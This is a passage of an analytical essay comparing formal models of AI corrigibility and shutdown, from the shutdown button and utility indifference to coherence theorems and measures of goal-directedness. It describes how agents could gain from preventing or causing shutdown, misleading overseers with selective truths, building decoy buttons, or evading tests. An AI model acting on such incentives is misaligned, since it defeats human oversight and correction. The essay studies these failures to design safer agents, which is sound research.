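- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, so any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

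Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to mislead its programmers or resist shutdown. Adding penalties for lying, blocking the off switch and so on to an ordinary goal would not achieve this, they argue, because the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers. It would therefore have a reason to look for methods that the penalties don't cover. They consider it a mistake to build a machine that runs this search, even if it never finds such a method.

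### The shutdown button

In their shutdown model, with one action before the button and one after, the programmers have written two utility functions. *U*ₙ describes the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, while *U*ₛ rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one utility function with these properties:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
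3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds new agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes *U*ₙ.

This list is already narrower than the informal requirements. It doesn't mention repairs, and it covers deception only where deception affects the button.

The simplest combination uses *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and pays a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 0.5. By giving up 1 unit of normal work, the agent can lower that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Its expected utility is then:

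| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

Soares and colleagues prove the general version. If the reward is low enough, the agent will give something up to prevent a press, and if it is high enough, the agent will give something up to cause one. In the second case, an agent that can't reach the button might do something harmful so that its programmers press it.

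A reward of 10 works here because it matches the value of normal work, but that value can change. If the agent wins a lottery, for example, continuing becomes worth more than 10, and the agent again has a reason to protect itself.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, proposed a reward that adjusts itself. If someone presses the button, the agent gets *U*ₛ plus a correction that depends on its first action *a*:

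$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then the same with and without a press, whatever it does first. It won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press, which solves the problem in the table. It still shuts down after a press, because the correction is already fixed when the agent takes its last action, so only *U*ₛ can affect that choice.

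The correction also removes the agent's reason to keep shutdown working. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines, and adding code that makes them obey the shutdown button lowers its expected utility from normal work from 10 to 9.99. Without that code, *U*ₛ is −1,000 after a press instead of 0. The correction is then 10 + 1,000, so the agent still ends up with 10 after a press. With the code, it ends up with 9.99. It therefore skips the code, however low *U*ₛ would be after a press.

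The agent can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose *U*ₙ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value of *U*ₙ given no press is then 10, so the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so raises its expected utility from 5 to 10.

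Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later variant that uses such reasoning, called causal indifference. It is based on what would happen if someone set the button from outside, so the agent can't treat a press as a sign of good luck. It also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building agents that won't stop. But it gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed, so the human may not know when to press the button.

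### The off-switch game

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled a robot whose goal is to satisfy the human's preferences but that is unsure what they are. The human's decision to switch it off therefore gives it useful information about those preferences.

Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for a human who never makes mistakes to decide, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting has the highest expected value, so the robot leaves the off switch alone.

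Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e\times 10 = 6 - 10e.$$

This is at least 2 only if *e* is at most 0.4. More generally, the robot waits only if the human's error rate is no higher than the probability the robot assigns to the action being bad. For example, a robot that is 99 percent sure that its action is good will ignore a human who errs 2 percent of the time.

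This is a problem because people most need an off switch when a robot is confident and wrong. Carey and Everitt report that later papers found such agents may ignore people who aren't fully rational, and may ignore instructions if they start with inaccurate beliefs about what people want.

Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize everyone's internal satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies people. The agent would be unsure whether to give people opiates or stimulants, and it would learn from their reactions. It would still resist being switched off, because it would be certain that it should give them drugs of some kind.

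### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley also asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Competence matters because developers could be tempted to build useful agents that don't shut down if the alternative is not useful.

The theorems of Soares and colleagues apply to agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley uses weaker conditions on an agent's preferences, so his results cover more agents. These results also give designers a list of possible solutions, since an agent that doesn't interfere with the shutdown button must violate at least one of the conditions.

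His agents have preferences over trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and over lotteries between trajectories. In the First Theorem, the agent chooses between Prevent, Leave and Cause. These might make the chance of a press 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and they change nothing else. The theorem has six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
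- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what would follow each action at the next step and judges the action by that prediction.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it tried to manipulate the button.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** moving probability between two prospects that the agent values equally makes no difference to it.
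- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting *X* instead of *Y*.

Under these conditions, an agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, and Cause if it prefers what follows a press. The proof first shows that the three actions are mixtures of the same two prospects, because the agent doesn't care about the attempt itself. Better Chances then implies that the agent picks the mixture with the highest probability of the prospect it prefers.

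An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows why that is difficult. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, the condition that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or values them equally. If such an agent has no preference between *X* and *Y*, then anything it likes better than *X* is also better than *Y*, and anything worse than *X* is also worse than *Y*. This is because Completeness implies that the agent values *X* and *Y* equally, and Transitivity then implies that every comparison with *X* also holds for *Y*.

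Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between 0 and 5 of them in either a short trajectory, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. Each short trajectory can then be exactly as good as at most one long trajectory, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory. In most situations it will therefore want the shutdown button pressed or want it left alone.

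Manipulating a shutdown button usually takes time and energy, which might discourage the agent. The Third Theorem is about how much an agent would give up to do it. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and Pareto Indifference, which means that only the utility at each step and the time of any shutdown matter to the agent. It also assumes that the agent is somewhat patient, in that, starting from some trajectory, it would give up *e* units of utility now for a larger gain later, and would refuse *e* extra units now if taking them meant a larger loss later.

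Such an agent has at least one of two preferences. It would rather give up the *e* units and keep running than keep them and be shut down before the later step, or it would rather be shut down before that step than take the *e* extra units and keep running. The proof compares the original trajectory with one that stops before the later step. If the agent finds the original at least as good as stopping, it prefers the sacrifice to stopping, because it prefers the sacrifice to the original. If it finds stopping better, it prefers stopping to the trade it refused, because it prefers the original to that trade.

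For example, a useful fact-finding agent should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. If it doesn't care whether shutdown comes a day later when it would find nothing on the extra day, it also prefers "0 today, 101 tomorrow, then shutdown" to "50 today, then shutdown". It would therefore give up 50 facts today to avoid the earlier shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more.

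The theorem compares trajectories and doesn't show that the agent can prevent a press by making that sacrifice. Thornley considers making agents less patient, which also makes them less useful. This could work if people can keep the sacrifice needed to manipulate the button larger than the agent would accept.

Developers could also train the agent to dislike manipulating the button, so that one condition of the First Theorem no longer holds. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent that learned not to block people's access to the button might still build a decoy button, make threats or ask another agent for help. The aversion might also be too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity.

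### Incomplete preferences

Utility indifference violates Option Set Independence and has well-known problems. Thornley suggests violating Completeness instead. An agent can lack a preference between two things without valuing them equally, which he calls a preferential gap. For example, someone who can't decide between a career in music and one in law probably won't be swayed by an extra dollar a year in law. If they valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra dollar would be enough to make them choose law.

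The fact-finding agent could have a preferential gap between every short trajectory and every long one. It would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when the trajectories are the same length, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs made up of a short trajectory and a long one. These preferences satisfy Transitivity because no chain of them connects a short trajectory to a long one.

A gap isn't enough to make the agent leave the button alone, because an agent with no preference between Prevent and Leave might do either. It also needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes one from Thornley's later work, in which the agent decides as though it couldn't affect how long it will keep running. Suppose Leave produces 2 facts if someone presses the button and 5 if nobody does. Prevent takes some effort, so it produces 1 and 4 respectively.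 Prevent makes a long trajectory more likely, but the agent ignores that and chooses Leave because it produces more facts in both cases.

Hudson objects that this can give too much weight to unlikely events. Suppose the button has a one-in-a-million chance of being pressed, but the agent gives equal weight to its being pressed and not being pressed. One plan produces 10 in either case. Another produces 8 if nobody presses the button and 13 if someone does. The agent picks the second plan because it averages 10.5, and almost always ends up with 8. Weights closer to the true probabilities would fix this example. But the weights can't follow the probabilities everywhere, because the agent would then again gain from changing the probabilities.

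### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt start from the human's interests. In their model, an AI system acts, a human decides whether to ask for shutdown, the system responds, and the human ends up with some utility. Zero is a neutral result. They call the system's policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the human asks for shutdown, the system and any agents it has built shut down with certainty.
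- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what the human can observe, stopping would be better on average than continuing.
- **Caution:** stopping the system would have an expected utility of at least zero.

Caution is required because a system could otherwise make itself indispensable. For example, if it had taken over a hospital's life support, even a vigilant human would never ask it to stop.

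A shutdown instructable policy provably gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks for shutdown and the system obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Its expected utility is therefore at least that of always stopping, which is at least zero by Caution.

Carey and Everitt consider a chatbot trained to keep people talking, where half the users gain 1 from a conversation and the other half lose 1. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate anyone and stops when asked, the second group leaves, and the average gain across all users is 1/2. They also consider a chatbot that manipulates its users' requests and then does the opposite of what they ask. It still stops when it should, because it has inferred what they really want. A good result therefore doesn't show that the user was in control, and this second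 chatbot isn't shutdown instructable.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition allows some manipulation. A system could cure cancer and also talk people into giving it more computing power, as long as the total effect is good. The definition also seems to allow a system to avoid shutdown by withholding information in some cases, though they claim that a cautious system that ensures vigilance can't do this. Suppose the system plans a treatment that is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, and it knows which it will be but doesn't tell the doctor. Letting it continue is worth 0.4 on average, so the doctor counts as vigilant without ever asking it to stop, even though a doctor who also knew the outcome would stop it in the bad cases.

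The theorem also doesn't show how to build such a system. Vigilance depends on the human as much as on the machine, so the same system could be instructable with one overseer and not with another. Vigilance also requires constant supervision.

### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims the first implementable framework for corrigibility, with a set of utilities that meets all five of the formal requirements from 2015. The agent proposes an action and can wait for approval, act without it or switch itself off. It can also send the human a message. Its utility has five parts:

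1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing how well it could achieve various other goals.
5. **Usefulness:** the ordinary task reward, which lies between −*B* and *B*.

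The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that usefulness can't outweigh safety. For example, let *B* be 1 and the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. An agent that waits but otherwise does as badly as possible gets 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. An agent that acts without approval but otherwise does as well as possible gets −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting always scores higher.

Nayebi proves that, in a single round with suitable weights, every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, keeps its impact minimal and only then pursues its task. The proof replaces each kind of bad behavior with the good alternative and checks that the total reward goes up. The result is less surprising than it may sound, since the agent waits mainly because waiting earns the biggest reward.

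#### How it does on the 2015 requirements

The agent shuts down in this model because the rules of the game end the action once the human refuses it. The theorem shows that the agent will give the human the chance to refuse.

It is less clear whether the agent has an incentive to prevent a refusal. It can't lie, but if several true messages have equally low impact, it sends the one that best serves its task. Suppose its task is to knock down a wall, and both "the work will be finished by noon" and "there is a gas pipe in this wall" are true. The first message is more likely to win approval. This freedom to choose does no harm if the task reward matches what people want, but Soares and colleagues assumed that the reward might be mistaken, which is the reason for having a button. The agent can also choose a message that encourages a refusal when that would increase its task reward.

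The single-round theorem doesn't cover the requirement about new agents. In the multi-round version, Nayebi defines creating an agent so that the new agent inherits the five utilities, which meets the requirement by assumption. The agent of Soares and colleagues failed this requirement because it wouldn't give up anything to make its machines obey the button. Nayebi's model doesn't include that choice.

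The theorem for many rounds has a further problem, because safe behavior now has to be worth more than anything the agent could gain later by misbehaving. The proof requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the maximum weighted rewards, where γ is the discount factor. Nayebi notes that increasing the weight on deference can make the deference margin large enough only if γ is below 0.5, and suggests clipping rewards otherwise. But the low-impact margin is at most the low-impact weight, and the paper's conditions make the sum more than 4.5 times that weight, so without clipping γ has to be below 0.1. Such an agent would prefer 1 unit of utility now to 9 in the next round, and Thornley expects that kind of impatience to make agents nearly useless.

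The theorem also allows for errors in what the agent has learned, but its bound on the chance of misbehavior grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ just under 0.1, ten rounds multiply the effect of an error by more than a billion.

Finally, the guarantee that people benefit over many rounds is almost vacuous as stated. It requires the agent's lowest expected task reward in any round to be at least *B*, which is also the highest possible reward. The agent would therefore have to perform perfectly in every round, and the formula then permits zero error. The single-round guarantee, which relies on Carey and Everitt's theorem, doesn't have this problem. It does need a vigilant human, because corrigibility alone doesn't ensure a good result. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who approves everything, including actions worth −2 when stopping would be worth −1.

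The framework comes closest to meeting the 2015 requirements in a single round, when the requirement about new agents is left out, so I would not call it a complete solution.

#### What nobody can check

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof turns any computer program into an agent that stays idle while the program runs and violates corrigibility if the program finishes. A program that could always predict these violations could also predict whether any given program will finish, which Turing proved no program can do.

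This result rules out a universal test that works on any agent, including one that an attacker has modified. It doesn't prevent people from verifying a particular agent, especially one designed to be easy to verify.

Nayebi claims that a randomized test can efficiently decide whether the chance of a violation within a limited number of steps is exactly zero. That seems too strong, because an agent could guess a 100-digit password at random and misbehave only if the guess is right. A feasible number of test runs would almost certainly miss this misbehavior, though they could show that violations are rare.

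### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson's method turns any ordinary goal into one that makes the agent accept updates, including shutdown. It does this by first giving the agent an option to refuse them without penalty.

Suppose an agent's task is worth 10, and unplugging its off switch lowers its payoff by 1. If it can't refuse a shutdown request, it may unplug the switch and get 9. If it can refuse without a penalty, it does best to leave the switch plugged in, do the task and refuse any request, so all of its resistance goes through one yes-or-no choice.

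The transformation then removes the reason to refuse. For each action, it calculates the long-run value under the original goal *if the agent refused updates*, and pays the agent that amount immediately, whether it refuses or not. It adds a small bonus for accepting:

| | Refuse updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 10 | **10.1** |
| Unplug the switch, then do the task | 9 | 9.1 |

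The agent does the task and accepts updates. The coin-and-arm trick also no longer works. If the agent refuses updates, pressing the button after tails changes nothing, so building the arm is still worth only 5, minus the utility lost by building it.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible when the agent's best actions would stay the same even if legitimate update signals had no effect on its goal. The main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until someone requests an update. It assumes that the original goal doesn't value avoiding updates for its own sake. The performance comparison also assumes that the environment doesn't react to which goal the agent has.

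The transformed agent cares only about its next reward, so it lacks the patience that Thornley's Third Theorem is about. Thornley expects such impatient agents to be useless. Hudson's agent can still make long-term plans, because each immediate reward includes a prediction of long-run value. This is probably the most interesting way around the theorem so far, although it depends on the prediction being good.

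The agent must also have the option to refuse, which it could use if it learned the wrong goal in training. Hudson also points out that if disrupting the update signal has no downside for the agent, it has no strict reason to avoid doing so, so developers have to make disruption worse for the agent.

An extended version covers agents that the original agent creates. It lets the original agent refuse updates on behalf of all of them, and penalizes any action that creates an agent without a corrigible goal. A second theorem shows that this works if the designers know exactly which actions to penalize. If the penalty is large, the agent would go to great lengths to keep its actions technically off the list of penalized ones. Soares and colleagues made a similar objection to penalties in general.

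Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds, neither of which involved a language model. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal while crossing tiles that might send shutdown signals. It was supposed to disable the source of illegitimate signals and leave the legitimate one alone. Agents with the transformed goal usually did so, and agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second, agents picked fruit and could receive an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. The transformed goal came closest to the intended behavior, but simply giving agents a large reward for being updated also worked well.

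An agent with the transformed goal doesn't resist correction, but it doesn't help with it either. If the off switch breaks by itself, repairing it takes effort and gains nothing under a calculation that assumes refusal. For the same reason, the agent wouldn't put effort into telling people about a mistake they might want to correct. Hudson suggests putting such duties into the original goal, so designers have to specify them correctly.

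### What the definitions leave out

| | Model | Main result | Missing from the informal idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | One agent, one button, two actions | Utility indifference makes the agent shut down but gives it no reason to keep shutdown working | Repairs, and deception about anything but the button |
| Thornley | An agent with preferences over lotteries | Agents that meet certain conditions try to control the button | Repairs, new agents and other kinds of correction |
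| Carey and Everitt | An AI system, a human's request and the human's utility | Obedience, vigilance and caution give a result that is neutral or better on average | Intentions, and manipulation with good overall effects |
| Nayebi | An agent that proposes actions and sends messages | The best policy in one round is to wait for approval and tell the truth | Selective truth-telling, and a reason to build corrigible agents |
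| Hudson | An agent that can refuse updates for free | The agent has no reason to resist and performs as well as before | Repairs, and keeping people informed |

Given these differences, corrigibility may not be a single property. Soares and colleagues describe it partly in terms of what an agent tries to do, since it must not *attempt* to manipulate anyone. Carey and Everitt define their version by behavior, which people can test without looking inside the system. They think formalizing corrigibility directly would probably require defining intent. Hudson defines it in terms of incentives.

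The same machine can meet one definition and fail another. Suppose an agent would disable its off switch if it could, but it is locked in a room away from the switch. It might be shutdown instructable, because it always stops when asked. Soares and colleagues warn against building a system that would resist shutdown but is unable to.

They also point to a conflict between their own requirements. An agent that keeps its successors shutdownable has to use resources that could have gone to its normal work. They don't know how much it should use, but there should be a limit, because otherwise the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still be shut down. A theorem can show what follows from a particular amount, but somebody has to choose it.

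Even "shut down" needs a definition. For a program on a single computer, it could mean saving its state and turning off the power. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately stopped controlling its cranes. If it first had to take down everything it had built, parts of the agent would need to keep running for days after someone pressed the shutdown button.

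## Can goal-directedness be defined or derived from axioms?

The theorems about power and shutdown start with agents that already have utility functions, or at least preferences. One reason to expect advanced AI systems to be like this is that a system with inconsistent preferences would keep losing things it wants. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley sets out this "coherence argument" before criticizing it:

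1. Certain theorems show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A dominated strategy does worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about, and better in no way.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies.
3. Such systems will therefore be representable as maximizing expected utility.

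People who make the argument usually add that these systems will appear goal-directed, seek resources and resist shutdown.

### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers cherries to apples, bananas to cherries and apples to bananas, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with an apple and $10. It pays to swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. It now has an apple and $7, although it could have kept the apple and $10. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

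This simple pump fails if the agent knows all three offers in advance. After the first swap, it has a cherry and $9. It knows that if it accepted the second swap, it would also accept the third and end up with an apple and $7. It prefers the cherry and $9, so it refuses the second swap. It also prefers the cherry and $9 to the apple and $10 it started with, so it has lost nothing by its own preferences. More careful money pumps are meant to work on agents that look ahead. According to Thornley, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published one in 2022 for each axiom of the theorem that people most often cite in the coherence argument.

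### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

That theorem concerns preferences over lotteries. Write *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* for the lottery that gives *X* with probability *p* and *Z* otherwise. There are four axioms. Completeness and Transitivity, familiar from Thornley's shutdown theorems, require that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that its preferences don't run in a circle, as the fruit trader's do. The other two are:

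- **Independence:** if *X* is better than *Y*, then *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* is better than *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z* whenever *p* is above zero.
- **Continuity:** if *X* is better than *Y*, and *Y* better than *Z*, then some mixture of *X* and *Z* is better than *Y*, and some other mixture of them is worse than *Y*.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function *u* such that, for all lotteries *X* and *Y*,

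$$X \text{ is at least as good as } Y \iff \sum_o X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o Y(o)\,u(o).$$

Here *X*(*o*) is the probability that *X* gives outcome *o*. The function *u* is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

The proof constructs *u* from the agent's choices. With finitely many outcomes, there is a best one and a worst one, which get utilities of 1 and 0. Suppose cherries are best, apples are worst, and a banana is as good as a 70 percent chance of a cherry and a 30 percent chance of an apple. The banana's utility is then 0.7. The axioms guarantee that each outcome has exactly one such number. Take a lottery that gives a banana or an apple with equal probability. Independence lets us replace the banana with its matching mixture, which gives a 35 percent chance of a cherry and a 65 percent chance of an apple. The lottery's expected utility is also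 0.35. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of a cherry and otherwise an apple, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of a cherry.

### What the Lean version confirms

The Lean proof in *From Axioms to Algorithms* covers finite sets of outcomes, but the continuity axiom printed in the paper is stronger than the usual one. It applies whenever *X* is at least as good as *Y*, *Y* is at least as good as *Z*, and *X* is better than *Z*, so *Y* can be *X* itself. In that case, the axiom requires some mixture of *X* and *Z* to be better than *X*. This contradicts independence, which implies that replacing part of *X* with something worse makes it worse.

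Therefore, only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy all the axioms, and a utility of 0 for every outcome represents its preferences. The Lean theorem is true, but it covers only such agents, so it doesn't apply to the paper's own example of a traveler who would rather visit Paris than a remote village.

This is nearly vacuous, but the kernel accepts it. It is probably easy to fix by restricting the axiom to cases where *X* is better than *Y* and *Y* is better than *Z*, and treating ties separately in the proof. The ordinary written theorem is not in doubt. But the machine check confirms almost nothing about expected utility when it uses the paper's version of continuity, which the paper describes as more precise than the classical one.

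### Does avoiding losses require complete preferences?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses or dominated strategies. Thornley goes through the other theorems that people cite for the first premise and finds that none of them establishes it:

| Theorem | What it shows | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
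| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to bets with a sure loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It doesn't mention preferences |
| Complete Class Theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for suitable probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

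Thornley also finds gaps in a 2007 paper by Omohundro that seems to be the source of the premise. Omohundro claims to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities, but he ignores Completeness and Continuity.

Completeness is the hardest axiom to derive from a money-pump argument. It rules out preferential gaps, which Thornley proposes as part of a solution to the shutdown problem. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't create a preference. If the agent starts with the egg and a dollar, it might swap both for the album, because it doesn't prefer what it has. It might then swap the album for the egg alone, leaving it a dollar poorer.

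The agent doesn't have to make both swaps, though. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, it would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Thornley argues that this policy blocks every money pump for Completeness and never makes the agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent gave up *A* and now has to choose between *B* and *C*. The policy could make it act against its preferences only if *B* were ruled out for being worse than *A* and *C* were even worse than *B*. But then both would be worse than *A*, and an agent that looks ahead wouldn't have given *A* up. The argument relies on strict preferences being transitive and on the agent knowing which trades are coming.

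Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume Completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with preferential gaps either.

One reply is that an agent with no preference between two things shouldn't object to swapping them in either direction. If we assume that it accepts every such swap, an agent with incomplete preferences can be money-pumped, and this result together with the Complete Class Theorem gives something that deserves the name "coherence theorem". But this simply assumes that the agent doesn't follow Thornley's policy. A designer could build an agent that accepts all such swaps or one that doesn't, and only the first would lose money.

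A better reply is that the policy amounts to a change of preferences. After turning down the egg and a dollar, the agent always chooses the album over the egg, just as it would if it preferred the album. But an agent that owned the album from the start might swap it for the egg, so the choice depends on what happened before. One could still describe the agent as maximizing utility by treating "the album after turning down the egg and a dollar" and "the album from the start" as different outcomes, but if outcomes can include the past, any agent can be described as maximizing utility.

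### Utility functions over whole histories

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects to the argument for this reason. Take any system whose action in each situation is fixed, and let *h* be a complete history of what happens to it and what it does. Define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the system would take,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

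The system always gets 1, so it maximizes *U* perfectly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that such descriptions also fit an "agent" that does nothing. The agent that paid $3 to swap fruit in a circle may value that exact history most, in which case its strategy wasn't dominated. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that coherence is consistent with any behavior. If so, coherence doesn't imply that a system will seek resources or resist shutdown.

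Shah's and Thornley's objections apply to different readings of the argument. If outcomes are things like fruit and money, maximizing expected utility restricts how an agent can behave, but the argument doesn't establish that advanced agents must do it. If outcomes are whole histories, all advanced agents maximize expected utility, but only in a sense so weak that a rock does too.

One reply is to require that utility depend only on what the agent ends up with. If money has value, no such utility function favors paying $3 to get the same apple back. This restriction is plausible for systems trained to produce results, but it is an additional assumption, and agents can avoid losses by their own standards without satisfying it.

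Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, looks for a nontrivial restriction in a very simple setting. He starts with caches, where a program stores results it has already computed. A cache of Fibonacci numbers that contains 5, 8 and 14 in a row is incoherent, because 5 and 8 add up to 13. An agent's stored values can conflict too. If a robot assigns a value of 8 to being in the kitchen and can always get there from the hall without penalty, it shouldn't assign a value of 5 to being in the hall. Consistency restricts the values here because they are assigned to a fixed list of states.

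Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments still describe a pressure toward goal-directedness. A system that already cares about outcomes to some extent has a reason to fix habits that interfere with those outcomes, and it may become more goal-directed by doing so. This seems right for systems that can notice and change their habits. The strength of the pressure is an empirical question, and systems under it may remain well short of full coherence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that maximizing expected utility exactly is intractable and often not worth the effort. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, likewise counts the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical picture.

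Grace's reply also depends on what "goal-directed" means. Shah doesn't define it formally, and "maximizes some utility function" doesn't work as a definition because it applies to everything.

### Three definitions and a thermostat

Several researchers have tried to define goal-directedness directly. To compare their definitions, suppose a room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm at the start of each minute. A thermostat turns the heater on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm, which makes the room comfortable. Doing the opposite would make a cold room freezing or a warm room hot.

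#### Agents and devices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, describe a definition that Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018. It uses Bayes' rule to compare two explanations of a system's behavior *b*, that it is an agent pursuing a goal or that it is just a device:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})}{P(b \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent}) + P(b \mid \text{device})\,P(\text{device})}.$$

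*P*(*b* | agent) is an average over many possible utility functions, with more weight on simpler ones. In the model, an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random.

For the thermostat, compare just one goal, "keep the room comfortable", with one rule, "on if cold, off if warm". Suppose both start with equal probability and the agent acts at random 10 percent of the time. The agent then takes the right action 95 percent of the time, while a device following the rule always does. The probability of 20 correct actions in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, if the thermostat is an agent, and 1 if it is a device. After observing them, the probability that the thermostat is an agent falls to about 26 percent.

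If the agent made errors less often, the two descriptions would be closer to tied, and the result would depend mostly on which is simpler. A goal description does better when the rule that matches it is long. For example, a courier who reaches any address in a city is easy to describe by the address, but a matching rule would have to list every turn from every corner.

#### A causal test

Kenton and colleagues (2023) instead ask whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Let *M* be the mechanism that connects the system's actions to their results, and let π be the system's policy. In simplified form, the system passes if there are two versions of the mechanism, *m* and *m′*, for which

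$$\pi \text{ under } do(M = m) \;\neq\; \pi \text{ under } do(M = m').$$

The *do* means that someone changes the mechanism from outside. Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that turning it on cools the room. An ordinary thermostat would still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so it fails the test. A thermostat that learns from experience would start turning the heater off when the room is cold, so it passes.

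The result depends on what we count as part of the system. The ordinary thermostat and its manufacturer together pass the test if the manufacturer would have designed the thermostat differently for a heater that cools. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that someone has to label by hand which variables represent mechanisms, and that the test gives only a yes or a no.

#### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

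MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behavior, compared with guessing at random. They start with a utility function *U*. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. These are the model policies, and they represent everything from complete incompetence to perfection. The score of a policy π is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right],$$

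where π′ ranges over the model policies, *D* over the system's decisions, Pa*_D* is the information available for a decision, and |*D*| is the number of possible actions.

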